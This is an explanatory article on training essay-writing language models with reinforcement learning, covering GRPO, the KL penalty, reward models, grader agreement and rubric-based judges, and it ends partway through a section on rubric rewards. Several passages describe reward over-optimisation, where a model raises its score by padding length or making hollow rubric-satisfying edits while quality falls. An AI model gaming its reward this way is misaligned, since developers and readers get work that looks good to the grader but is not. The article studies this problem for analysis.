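# Reinforcement learning on essay writing: how to define the reward, and why the grader limits the result

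## How reward trains a writing model

Reinforcement learning on essay writing trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write better essays. The model writes several essays on the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and a training program adjusts the model to make writing like the high-scoring essays more likely. Researchers developed the method on games and control problems, and it has since worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Because an essay has no answer to check, a person or a program has to grade it, and the model gets better at earning those grades.

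### Learning by imitation

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks an end marker. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every possible essay therefore has some probability under a given model, usually tiny, and training raises or lowers these probabilities.

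Training starts with imitation. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model does little except continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later stages of training, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Developers then fine-tune the model by repeating the same calculation on prompts paired with good responses, around ten thousand in early recipes and around a million in later ones. After that, the model answers "Paris". A developer who wanted essays would include essay prompts and good essays in this data.

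In both stages the target is a text that already exists. Reinforcement learning adds a step in which the model writes its own essays and gets feedback on them. According to Lambert, fine-tuning on examples pushes the model token by token towards one particular response, while reinforcement learning works on whole responses and teaches the model which are better and which to avoid.

Reinforcement learning and imitation can produce very different results. Lambert reports an experiment in which Chu and colleagues trained models to navigate city streets by compass directions, then tested them with "left" and "right" instead. Accuracy per step on the changed task was 80.8% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while imitation of examples cut it to 1.3%. Navigation has right answers, however, so the experiment doesn't show how reinforcement learning performs when the reward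 is doubtful.

### One step, with a sum

The technical literature calls the model being trained the policy, but "writer" is a plainer word for a model that writes essays. The grader is the person or program that gives each piece of writing a number, called the reward.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training a model with rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for mathematical problems. The older standard method needed a second neural network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward for each prompt. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the estimate.

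Suppose a model gives four answers to the prompt "What is 17 + 26?" A checking program compares each answer with 43 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same rule for this kind of training.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | up |
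| 33 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | down |
| 42 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | down |
| 43 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | up |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages come to +1, −1, −1 and +1. (There are two conventions for computing a standard deviation, and *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by three instead of four inside the formula gives a spread of 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87. The signs stay the same.)

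The training program then changes the model's parameters slightly so that tokens in answers with positive advantage become more probable in their context, and tokens in answers with negative advantage become less probable. Most versions also limit how much one batch of samples can change a token's probability. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and new samples from the updated model.

If only one of the four answers is right, the mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert notes that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and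 80% of the time.

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. Their model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, rose from 82.9% to 88.2%. The rewards came from a reward model, a neural network trained to score answers, rather than from a comparison with the answer key. GRPO needs only a number for each sample, from any source, so it can work without an exact check.

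### The penalty for drifting

Reward is often only half of what training maximises. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, the training program takes texts that the current model has produced, subtracts the logarithm of each text's probability under the starting model from the logarithm under the current model, and averages the differences. The difference is 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) for a text that has become ten times as probable, and zero for a text whose probability has not changed. The weight β sets how strongly drift from the starting model is penalized. Shao and colleagues used 0.04 and applied the penalty token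 by token.

There are two reasons to keep the model close to its starting point. First, the starting model already writes grammatical, informed prose, and training on reward without restraint can erode such abilities. Second, the reward may be wrong. A learned score only approximates what people care about, and a model that moves far enough can produce texts that score highly for bad reasons, so the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, and a later section covers it.

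The mathematics of the penalty has a consequence that matters for everything that follows. Lambert derives the model that would do best on this objective, if training could reach it exactly:

best probability of a text = starting probability × e^(reward/β) / a constant for that prompt

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two essays on a prompt, and the grader gives the first 1 and the second 0. After training, the first is about 7 times as probable as the second if β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as probable if β is 0.1. On this account, training can favour one essay over another only through the reward, so if the grader gives both the same number, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, even if one is far better.

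Developers who train on mathematics often leave the penalty out. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it and uses a rule-based check to assign rewards. Lambert attributes the trend to longer training runs and to rewards that are less open to over-optimisation, since a model gains little from drifting towards strange texts when only correct answers are rewarded. Even without the penalty, the model's drift is somewhat limited because reinforcement learning works on texts that the model already produces with some frequency. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many ways of doing well on a new task, this kind of training tends towards those close to the original model. Neither argument gives much reason to trust an essay grader without a penalty, because the grader can misjudge texts well within the range of what the model already writes.

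### An essay in place of the sum

Now let the prompt be "Write an essay on whether cities should ban private cars". The writer can still produce four essays. Given a reward for each, the program can compute the advantages with the same formula and raise or lower probabilities as before. The KL penalty is also unchanged, since it needs only the two models. But the program can't compute the rewards the same way, because there is no correct answer, like 43 for the sum, to compare the essays with.

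If a grader gives the four essays marks of 71, 74, 70 and 73 out of 100, the mean is 72 and the advantages are roughly −0.6, +1.3, −1.3 and +0.6. Marks of 40, 70, 30 and 60 produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A four-mark difference that a second reading might have reversed therefore changes the writing model as much as a forty-mark difference. Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division because it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Their version would also keep these two sets of marks distinct. It would not help if the grader gave every competent essay the same mark, because the advantages would all be zero and the model would not be updated.

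Each essay also gets a single score, and in the basic method every token shares the same advantage. A clumsy opening paragraph in the best essay of the group therefore becomes more probable, along with the argument that earned the high score. Training can correct this over thousands of groups, but only if the grader lowers an essay's score for a clumsy opening.

Standard GRPO divides each text's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long bad essay is penalised less per token than a short bad one. According to *OR Else*, a variant called Dr. GRPO addresses a bias of this kind that can favour ever longer responses. A model's essays might therefore get longer even if the grader doesn't prefer longer essays.

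### Checks and grades

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check against a fact. Lambert gives two examples. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with 77. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and tests its output. To score an explanation of opportunity cost, by contrast, a grader has to judge its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, which it can't do by looking up an answer.

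Essays are hard to check because there is no test for whether an essay is good. Having many good answers is not the obstacle, since any programming task also has many correct solutions. Lambert recalls that the group that coined "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" first meant to call it learning from "ground truth", and that the two differ because a test can verify code without there being one right solution. A program can check parts of an essay, such as its word count or whether it has a required heading, but an essay can pass every such check and still be dull or wrong.

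In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what human raters tend to like (quoted in Willison, 2024). He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. At the time, he saw no convincing large-scale reinforcement learning on language models in open-ended domains.

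That was before verifiable rewards became widely used. By December 2025 Karpathy was describing them as the major new stage of training that year, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes. A month earlier he had named three conditions for a task that a model can practise, which Willison (2025) also records: the model can start afresh, it can make many attempts efficiently, and some automatic process can reward each attempt. Code turned out to meet all three well enough. Essay writing easily meets the first two, but it is difficult to reward automatically.

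In an April 2026 statement that Willison quotes, Karpathy attributes the progress in code partly to programming's explicit rewards, such as tests that pass or fail, whereas writing is "much harder to explicitly judge". He also says that code earns more from business customers, so laboratories put more effort into it. Some of the gap between code and prose may therefore exist because laboratories have neglected prose, not because closing the gap is impossible.

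Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, held that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that for writing a "council of LLM judges" (several language models grading together) might give something reasonable. In the same talk, he complained that models produce code that works but is bloated and awkward, and guessed that "there may be no aesthetics reward, or it is not good enough." Training against tests had improved what the tests measure, but the quality a good programmer would recognise on reading the code had lagged behind. That quality is much nearer to what makes an essay good.

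Developers already train models on graded responses as well as on answers that can be checked. DeepSeek R1, an early and influential reasoning model, is one example. Lambert describes a final stage of its training that mixes verifiable problems with general requests, where reward models score the responses. A writing model can likewise train on graded essays. The result depends on the source of the score, which could be human marks, a learned reward model, a list of criteria, another language model, or something other than a grader's opinion. That source also limits the result, because training can favour a better essay over a worse one only if the better essay gets a higher score.

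## From human marks to a learned score

People read essays too slowly to supply the reward directly. Shao and colleagues' training run in mathematics, for example, involved scoring about nine million answers. An efficient English teacher might read and evaluate an essay in 20 minutes, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. At that speed, marking nine million essays would take one teacher about 1,500 years of full-time work.

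Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then grades everything the writing model produces. Its scores can differ from true quality because people misjudged the essays or because the reward model predicts their judgements incorrectly.

### What a human grade measures

A reader may give an essay a high mark because they enjoyed it, an expert because it meets the standards of good writing in some tradition, and an examiner or editor mostly because it does its job, such as persuading voters or explaining a tax rule. These judgements overlap, because clear prose helps with all of them, but a reward model learns only the kind in its training data. Votes on a website show what readers liked and edits by trained writers show expert standards, but neither shows whether an argument changed readers' minds or left them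 better informed.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found that the job of a text affects what graders object to. They asked 19 people from fields including writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. From the answers they built a taxonomy of seven flaws under three headings:

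- **Information utility:** too little substance for the length (density), or material that is off the point (relevance).
- **Information quality:** false claims (factuality), or a slanted or missing point of view (bias).
- **Style quality:** repetition and formula (structure), poor organisation (coherence), or wordy, stilted or needlessly complex language (tone).

Professional copy-editors then marked these flaws in news articles and in short answers to search queries, and decided whether each text was slop overall. All seven flaws made that verdict more likely. Factual errors and poor structure predicted it best in the search answers, while style, thin or irrelevant content, and bias mattered more in the news articles. Graders might likewise apply different standards to policy essays and personal ones, so a reward model trained on one kind could score the other poorly.

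### How far graders agree

The classic study of disagreement over essays is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961). In it, 53 readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 0 means their grades were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly.

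The spread of grades exaggerates how much the readers disagreed. With 53 readers per paper, a few eccentric ones are enough to fill most of the scale, and Diederich and colleagues deliberately left the readers to their own standards to expose the differences. The correlation is a better guide. If each grade consists of a merit that all readers perceive plus an independent error, a correlation of .31 means that the shared merit accounts for about 31% of the variation in one reader's grades. Diederich and colleagues did find a substantial core of agreement, along with five "schools of thought", groups of readers with similar standards. In an earlier and smaller study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) similarly found considerable general agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, along with three weak schools that might have been due to chance.

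Graders can agree much more closely when they share a standard. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), contract law professors at 16 schools each graded the same 80 exam answers on a five-point scale and agreed closely. Students' grades on that question also correlated .71 with their grades for the whole course, so the marks reflected something lasting about the students. All the answers addressed one legal question and all the graders taught the subject, which probably explains much of the agreement. Training helps less than one might hope. The Hechinger Report describes raters who had three hours of training and gave school essays exactly the same mark on a six-point scale only about half the time.

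Experts on prose can disagree too. Three of the copy-editors in the slop study judged the same 45 news articles and 10 search answers. Shaib and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall verdict of "slop", the three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. A second measure, less sensitive to how rarely graders use a label, gave 0.07 to 0.21. Yet when the copy-editors highlighted faulty passages, 64% to 80% of the highlights overlapped between any two of them. They gave the overall verdict before studying the text for flaws, so it was partly a first impression. The results suggest that good readers can largely agree on where an essay goes wrong and still disagree about how much it matters.

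Reward models mostly learn from choices between two texts. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, found that their hired raters agreed on such choices about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This disagreement limits the measured accuracy of any predictor. Suppose that every pair contains a response that most raters would choose, and that each rater picks it with the same probability. For two raters to agree 73% of the time, that probability must be about 84%. A perfect predictor of the majority's choice would therefore match a single rater only about 84% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% or 80% on this kind of data can be close to the best possible.

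### Why developers ask for comparisons

Graders also disagree on marks because they use the scale differently. A strict reader might give two essays 60 and 65 while a lenient one gives them 80 and 85. They agree on which essay is better and by how much, but the strict reader's mark for the better essay is 15 points below the lenient reader's mark for the worse one. Asking readers only which essay is better removes this disagreement.

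*UniCreative* (2026), which describes a reward model for creative writing, gives related reasons. A mark such as "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. Marks also vary with the difficulty of the prompt, and comparing two texts on the same prompt removes that effect. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps marks as a supplement. Some developers also ask raters how much better one text is. Raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no middle option, so they had to choose one text over the other. Developers usually reduce such answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

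A comparison between two essays doesn't record how good either one is. Choosing between two poor essays produces the same kind of label as choosing between two excellent ones.

### From comparisons to a score

Training needs a number for each essay, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, gets one from comparisons. It assumes that every essay has a score, r, and that the probability of a reader preferring essay A to essay B depends only on the difference between their scores:

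P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next token, with one that outputs a single number. They run it on both essays in a pair and compute a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

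loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the model gives essay A a score of 2.0 and essay B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a reader prefers A. If the reader chose A, the loss is 0.20, and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the reader chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores towards each other. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the essay the reader didn't choose, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. If 82 out of 100 readers choose A and 18 choose B, the pushes balance, since 82 × 0.18 equals 18 × 0.82, and the gap stays at 1.5.

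The gap between two scores thus reflects the share of readers who prefer one essay, which can differ greatly from how strongly they prefer it. If 95% of readers slightly prefer an essay with its typing errors corrected, the correction adds 2.9 points. If a daring new opening thrills 60% of readers and annoys the rest, it adds 0.4. A writer trained on this reward therefore gains much more from removing small annoyances than from taking a risk that many readers would love.

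Scores can't accurately represent some patterns of preference. If three readers rank three essays A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three essays the same score, and a model trained on those scores would learn nothing from the group. Lambert lists other ways real preferences depart from the theory behind a single score. Preferences change over time, depend on how the interface frames the question, and combine several qualities, such as honesty, tone, length and taste.

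A different design, the generative reward model, reads two texts and writes "A" or "B" to indicate the better one, sometimes after some reasoning. Developers then have to turn these choices into a number for each text. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) picked one text in each group at random as a reference. Every other text earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This method needs only one comparison per text, but it loses detail. If the reference is the weakest text in the group, all the others earn +1, however much they differ in quality.

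### How well learned scores predict readers' choices

Researchers test reward models on pairs of texts that were not in the training data. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the text that people preferred, so guessing gets 50%.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) took its comparisons from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where members post stories in response to a prompt and other members vote for the ones they like. It paired stories on the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as better. Each story needed at least ten votes, and the two vote totals had to differ by at least a quarter. The winner also had to be the later post, because early posts have longer to collect votes. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

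The best reward model of each design reached 78%. Ten language models also judged the pairs without special training. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and the weakest scored between 58% and 60%. *UniCreative* reports 80.7% for a later reward model, apparently on the same test.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, relied on expert edits instead. They point out that two separately written texts may differ in many ways at once and may both be bad. Their training data came from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that expert writers had revised. The revised paragraph counts as better than the original, and both have a quality score from 1 to 10. Their best Writing Quality Reward Model learned from the comparisons and the scores together. It reached 74% on a benchmark of 4,729 pairs drawn from five datasets, while the best language-model judge, OpenAI's o3, reached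 64%. (Scores alone gave 73% and comparisons alone 68%, a rare case of marks beating comparisons, though most of the difference came from one set of 144 pairs.)

That 74% is an average of very uneven results. The reward model was almost perfect on one dataset, which pairs human writing with AI writing. A commercial AI detector, which isn't designed to judge quality, was perfect on the same dataset. On the other four datasets the reward model scored 81%, 73%, 67% and 51%, an average of 68%. Part of the 74% therefore reflects an ability to recognise AI text.

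Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the scores on new writing. They took 100 AI drafts, generated 20 edited versions of each, and asked nine professional writers to rank the original, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. The highest-reward edit had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. Overall, the experts' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time, and 72% when the scores of the two versions being compared differed by more than a point. An individual expert agreed with the reward model's preference only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

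During training, a writing model's essays on one prompt may all score within half a point of each other, and at gaps that small the ranking is only slightly better than chance. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so these small differences would affect training as strongly as large ones.

Professional screenwriters supplied Li and colleagues with over 4,000 labelled pairs of story continuations for training and another 500 for testing. The resulting generative reward model, which reasons in writing before it chooses, agreed with the screenwriters 68% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size agreed only 54% of the time, although that design did as well as any on LitBench.

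*WritingPreferenceBench*, a test introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), is meant to exclude easy cases. Twenty language models wrote responses in 51 categories, in English and Chinese, and an automatic filter discarded those with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, and the test included a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better. On average, four conventional reward models picked the preferred response 52.7% of the time, and 14 language-model judges did so 53.9% of the time. The 52.7% figure is approximate because the published results give two unrelated reward models identical English scores in seven of the eight categories, which looks like a copying error.

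One generative reward model did far better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* credits the model's design, in which it reasons before choosing. But two other models with that design scored 57% and 63% in English, and in LitBench, adding written reasoning to a generative reward model cut its accuracy from 78% to 72%. The high score still shows that a model can predict these annotators' choices fairly well, so disagreement between people can't fully explain the failures.

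| Source | Whose judgements | What they judged | Best reward model | Best general-purpose judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | Stories by people | 78% | 73% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Expert writers, plus one set of crowd votes | Human and AI texts | 74% | 64% |
| Li and colleagues | Screenwriters | Story continuations | 68% | 62% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Trained annotators | AI texts in 51 categories (English results) | 82% | 69% |

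The percentages can't be compared across rows, because the pairs differ in difficulty. All the general-purpose judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the last column may understate what current models can do.

Most of this evidence also concerns stories, and none of these tests gives a separate figure for essays. *WritingPreferenceBench* groups argumentative essays with product manuals and meeting minutes, and other essays with biographies and reviews. In English, the best reward model it tested scored 79% on the first group and 91% on the second. The four conventional models scored between 48% and 65% on the first and between 55% and 61% on the second.

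### Whose taste the score records

A learned score reflects the taste of the people who supplied its labels, and Reddit voters have particular tastes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and noticed that the winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. They also fitted a simple statistical model to features of the stories. Detailed inner thoughts and witty or dark dialogue counted in a story's favour, while long passages of world-building and sustained first-person narration counted against it. A personal essay is almost entirely first-person narration, so a reward model trained on these votes might give one a lower score because of its genre.

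The learned scores transfer poorly from one group of readers to another. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on the five datasets in Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark. It scored 67% on pairs of texts by human writers, but only 47% to 54% on the other four datasets, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Writing Quality Reward Model, which learned from expert edits, scored 51% on the one dataset of ordinary users' votes. Differences in taste are probably only part of the cause, because Fein and colleagues' model had learned from complete Reddit stories by people, while much of the benchmark is AI-written text, including versions of the same text that barely differ.

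A reward model has to grade AI-written text in training, so its accuracy on that text is important. Fein and colleagues tested this by generating 64 AI stories for each of 40 prompts and selecting those with the highest and lowest reward. Crowd workers preferred the top story to the bottom one only 56.4% of the time. A model with 78% accuracy on human stories was thus barely useful for choosing between the AI stories it scored highest and lowest. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports a different gap. An automatic method for judging stories was right on 94% of pairs in which both stories came from language models, but on only 54% of pairs with one human story and one from a model.

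Researchers still use such scores to compare language models. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) measures creativity partly by how often a model's stories win under a reward model that predicts Reddit votes. Given the 56.4% result, such a win is weak evidence that people would prefer the story.

Averages over genres can hide further differences. In *WritingPreferenceBench*, one conventional reward model scored 18% on Chinese poetry and 62% on role-playing, while another scored 82% on the same poetry. *Beyond Correctness* takes such differences as a sign that the models rely on crude rules of thumb for each genre. Some of the variation may be noise, because the poetry set may be tiny. The exact poetry scores, 18.2% and 81.8%, match two and nine correct answers out of eleven.

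### Length and polish

Reward models can raise their accuracy by using features that only correlate with quality. Length is the best-known example. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their Reddit data for length, the story with more votes was also the longer one in 65% of pairs. A reward model they trained on the unbalanced data strongly favoured the longer story in most cases, and reached only 70% on the balanced test. Balancing the lengths reduced this bias. Learning from comparisons had not prevented it, although *UniCreative* argues that comparisons reduce bias towards long texts.

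Readers may have good reason to prefer longer stories, if the people who write them also take more care. But a model trained against the score can raise it by adding words, which is much easier than taking care. Shaib and colleagues cite work by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that reward models also give too much weight to visible structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

A learned score can also reward polish instead of quality. According to *Beyond Correctness*, reward models reach 95% on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a standard test whose paired responses often differ in safety, factual accuracy or how well they follow instructions. They reach only 52.7% on pairs without such differences, which suggests that conventional reward models mostly detect errors. Some of the drop must come from the pairs themselves, since people agree less about style than about facts. Still, Chakrabarty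 and colleagues found a similar pattern: one widely used reward model scored 93% on RewardBench and 60.5% on their writing benchmark.

A model trained to write essays would improve quickly at first, while the reward model can still penalise mistakes and ignored instructions. Once every essay in a group is free of mistakes and on topic, the remaining differences in reward would have little to do with which essay is best.

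### Few labels from the best readers

The least selected readers provide the most judgements. LitBench has over 43,000 training pairs from Reddit voters, while Li and colleagues had about 4,000 from screenwriters and Chakrabarty and colleagues had 1,282 edited paragraphs. *WritingPreferenceBench* used four annotators for English and seven for Chinese.

Cost is only part of the reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three short texts, which yields 30 comparisons. At that rate, one expert judgment per pair for a training set the size of LitBench's would cost about $150,000. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, and says buyers throw out much of the first batches while they work out what to ask for. A large laboratory could easily afford the expert labels. It may be harder to find enough excellent readers, give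 them time to read whole essays, and decide what to do when they disagree.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap without having experts read more work. Li and colleagues added pairs on which several language models agreed, so the data reflects those models' preferences as well as the screenwriters'. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their reward model, trained only on AI paragraphs and edits of them, had not fully learned to reward better human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing rather than grading each paragraph. The retrained model then gave work by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for various language models writing from short prompts. That ordering is plausible, but a model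 that had only learned to tell published human prose from AI prose could also produce it.

### Accuracy and usefulness as a reward

Developers want a reward model that improves the writer, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs measures this only indirectly. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The evidence on whether more accurate reward models produce better writers is mixed.

Li and colleagues trained two story-writing models by the same method, one with their generative reward model, which was 68% accurate, and one with the much less accurate Bradley–Terry model. Human judges preferred stories from the model trained with the generative reward in 62.7% of comparisons. That model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of comparisons and lost in 25.4%, with the rest tied. So a reward model that disagrees with screenwriters almost a third of the time can still produce a clear improvement.

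*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that in creative writing, reward models that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs, but those that answered at once gave better results when used for training. Those results were judged by a larger reward model, which had learned from Reddit votes and also answered without reasoning. The paper acknowledges that part of the advantage could come from this similarity and might not reflect human preference.

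## Scoring essays with rubrics and language-model judges

Training a reward model takes thousands of human comparisons. A developer can avoid collecting them by using an ordinary language model as a judge, which means giving it the writing prompt, an essay and written instructions, and asking it to evaluate the essay. During training, a program sends each essay to the judge instead of a human reader and converts the judge's reply into a reward.

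In the tests described above, general-purpose judges matched readers' choices less often than the best reward models did. Developers still use judges because editing the instructions lets them change the standard without gathering new labels. People still shape the grades, but they do so by describing good writing in advance instead of reading the essays.

### Scores, comparisons and fixed references

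The simplest verdict is an absolute score, such as a mark from 1 to 10, but judges tend to score generously. *QUEST* (2026), which describes training models to research a question and write a report, first had a judge rate each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied. About half the scores were close to the maximum, which made it hard to tell good reports from poor ones. The paper attributes this to the judge having nothing to compare a report with and tending to please the user.

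A judge can instead read two texts and say which is better. *Writing-Zero* (2025) instructs the judge to write criteria for the particular request, compare the two texts, assign weights that add up to 100%, and then score both. The judge in *UniCreative* also writes criteria for each request before it compares. A comparison gives the judge a point of reference, but the reward depends heavily on which text the model's writing is compared with. When *QUEST* compared each report with one from a stronger model, the model in training lost nearly every time. Almost every reward was therefore zero, and the model had almost nothing to learn from.

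Opponents of similar strength are easy to find within the group of essays the model has just written. *ArenaRL* (2026) runs a tournament among a model's answers to one prompt and turns the final ranking into rewards:

reward = 1 − rank / (number of answers − 1)

The best essay has rank 0, so four essays get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. These rewards always cover the full range, even when the four essays are almost equally good and their order is mostly noise. They also don't measure whether the whole group is better than essays the model wrote earlier in training.

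*Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) compares each new answer with a small, fixed set of reference answers. The researchers collect these before training and rank them from weak to strong. A judge compares the new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the new answer wins. Even a weak model can beat some of the references, which avoids the problem in *QUEST*. On four subjective tasks and with two different models, this method clearly outperformed existing ones, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed.

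Suppose a model writes four essays on banning private cars, and a judge grades them in three ways:

| Essay | Mark out of 10 | Reward from rank in the group | Share of ten references beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| C | 8 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0.4 |

The marks don't separate the first three essays. The ranking does, but it puts B as far ahead of C as C is ahead of D. Comparing each essay with the ten references puts B and C level and D well behind, and one mistaken comparison changes a reward by only 0.1. This takes 40 comparisons, against four readings for the marks. The references also need to include excellent essays, because any essay that beats all ten earns 1, however much better it is.

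### Adding up the criteria

The instructions for a judge often include a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. The criteria may be broad dimensions, such as clarity, that each get a score, or narrow yes-or-no questions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques express more but are hard to turn into a number. Criteria with several described levels fall between the two.

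Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula for a checklist:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9, and a response earns those points by avoiding the mistake.

Here is a very short essay to grade with those weights:

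> Cities should ban private cars. Parked cars fill streets that could hold trees, café tables and children's games. Wherever cars have gone, shops have done better. Some drivers will complain, but people always complain about change. The car has had its century, and the street can have the next one.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position on a ban | 1.0 | Yes | The first sentence states it |
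| Answers a serious objection, such as the needs of disabled people | 0.7 | No | It dismisses complaints without answering any |
| Describes concretely what could replace cars | 0.3 | Yes | Trees, café tables and games |
| Avoids sweeping factual claims without evidence | 0.9 | No | The claim about shops has no support |

The essay meets criteria worth 1.3 out of 2.9, so its reward is 0.45. Adding the flat sentence "Disabled people could apply for permits" would raise the reward to 0.69. Deleting the claim about shops would raise it to 0.76, and making both changes would raise it to the maximum of 1. The closing sentence is arguably the best one, but no criterion covers style, so the model could drop it without lowering the reward.

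The formula also lets strengths make up for faults. An essay that never takes a position but meets the second and third criteria would earn 1.0 out of 2.9, the same as an essay that takes a position but meets no other criterion. A developer who objects to this has to change the weights or make the first criterion a condition for earning any reward.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In the best-known test of rubric rewards, Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science and had OpenAI models write a rubric for every question, averaging about 7.5 criteria. The rubric-writing model could see a reference answer as a substitute for an expert's knowledge. A small language model then wrote 16 responses to each question, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, graded them.

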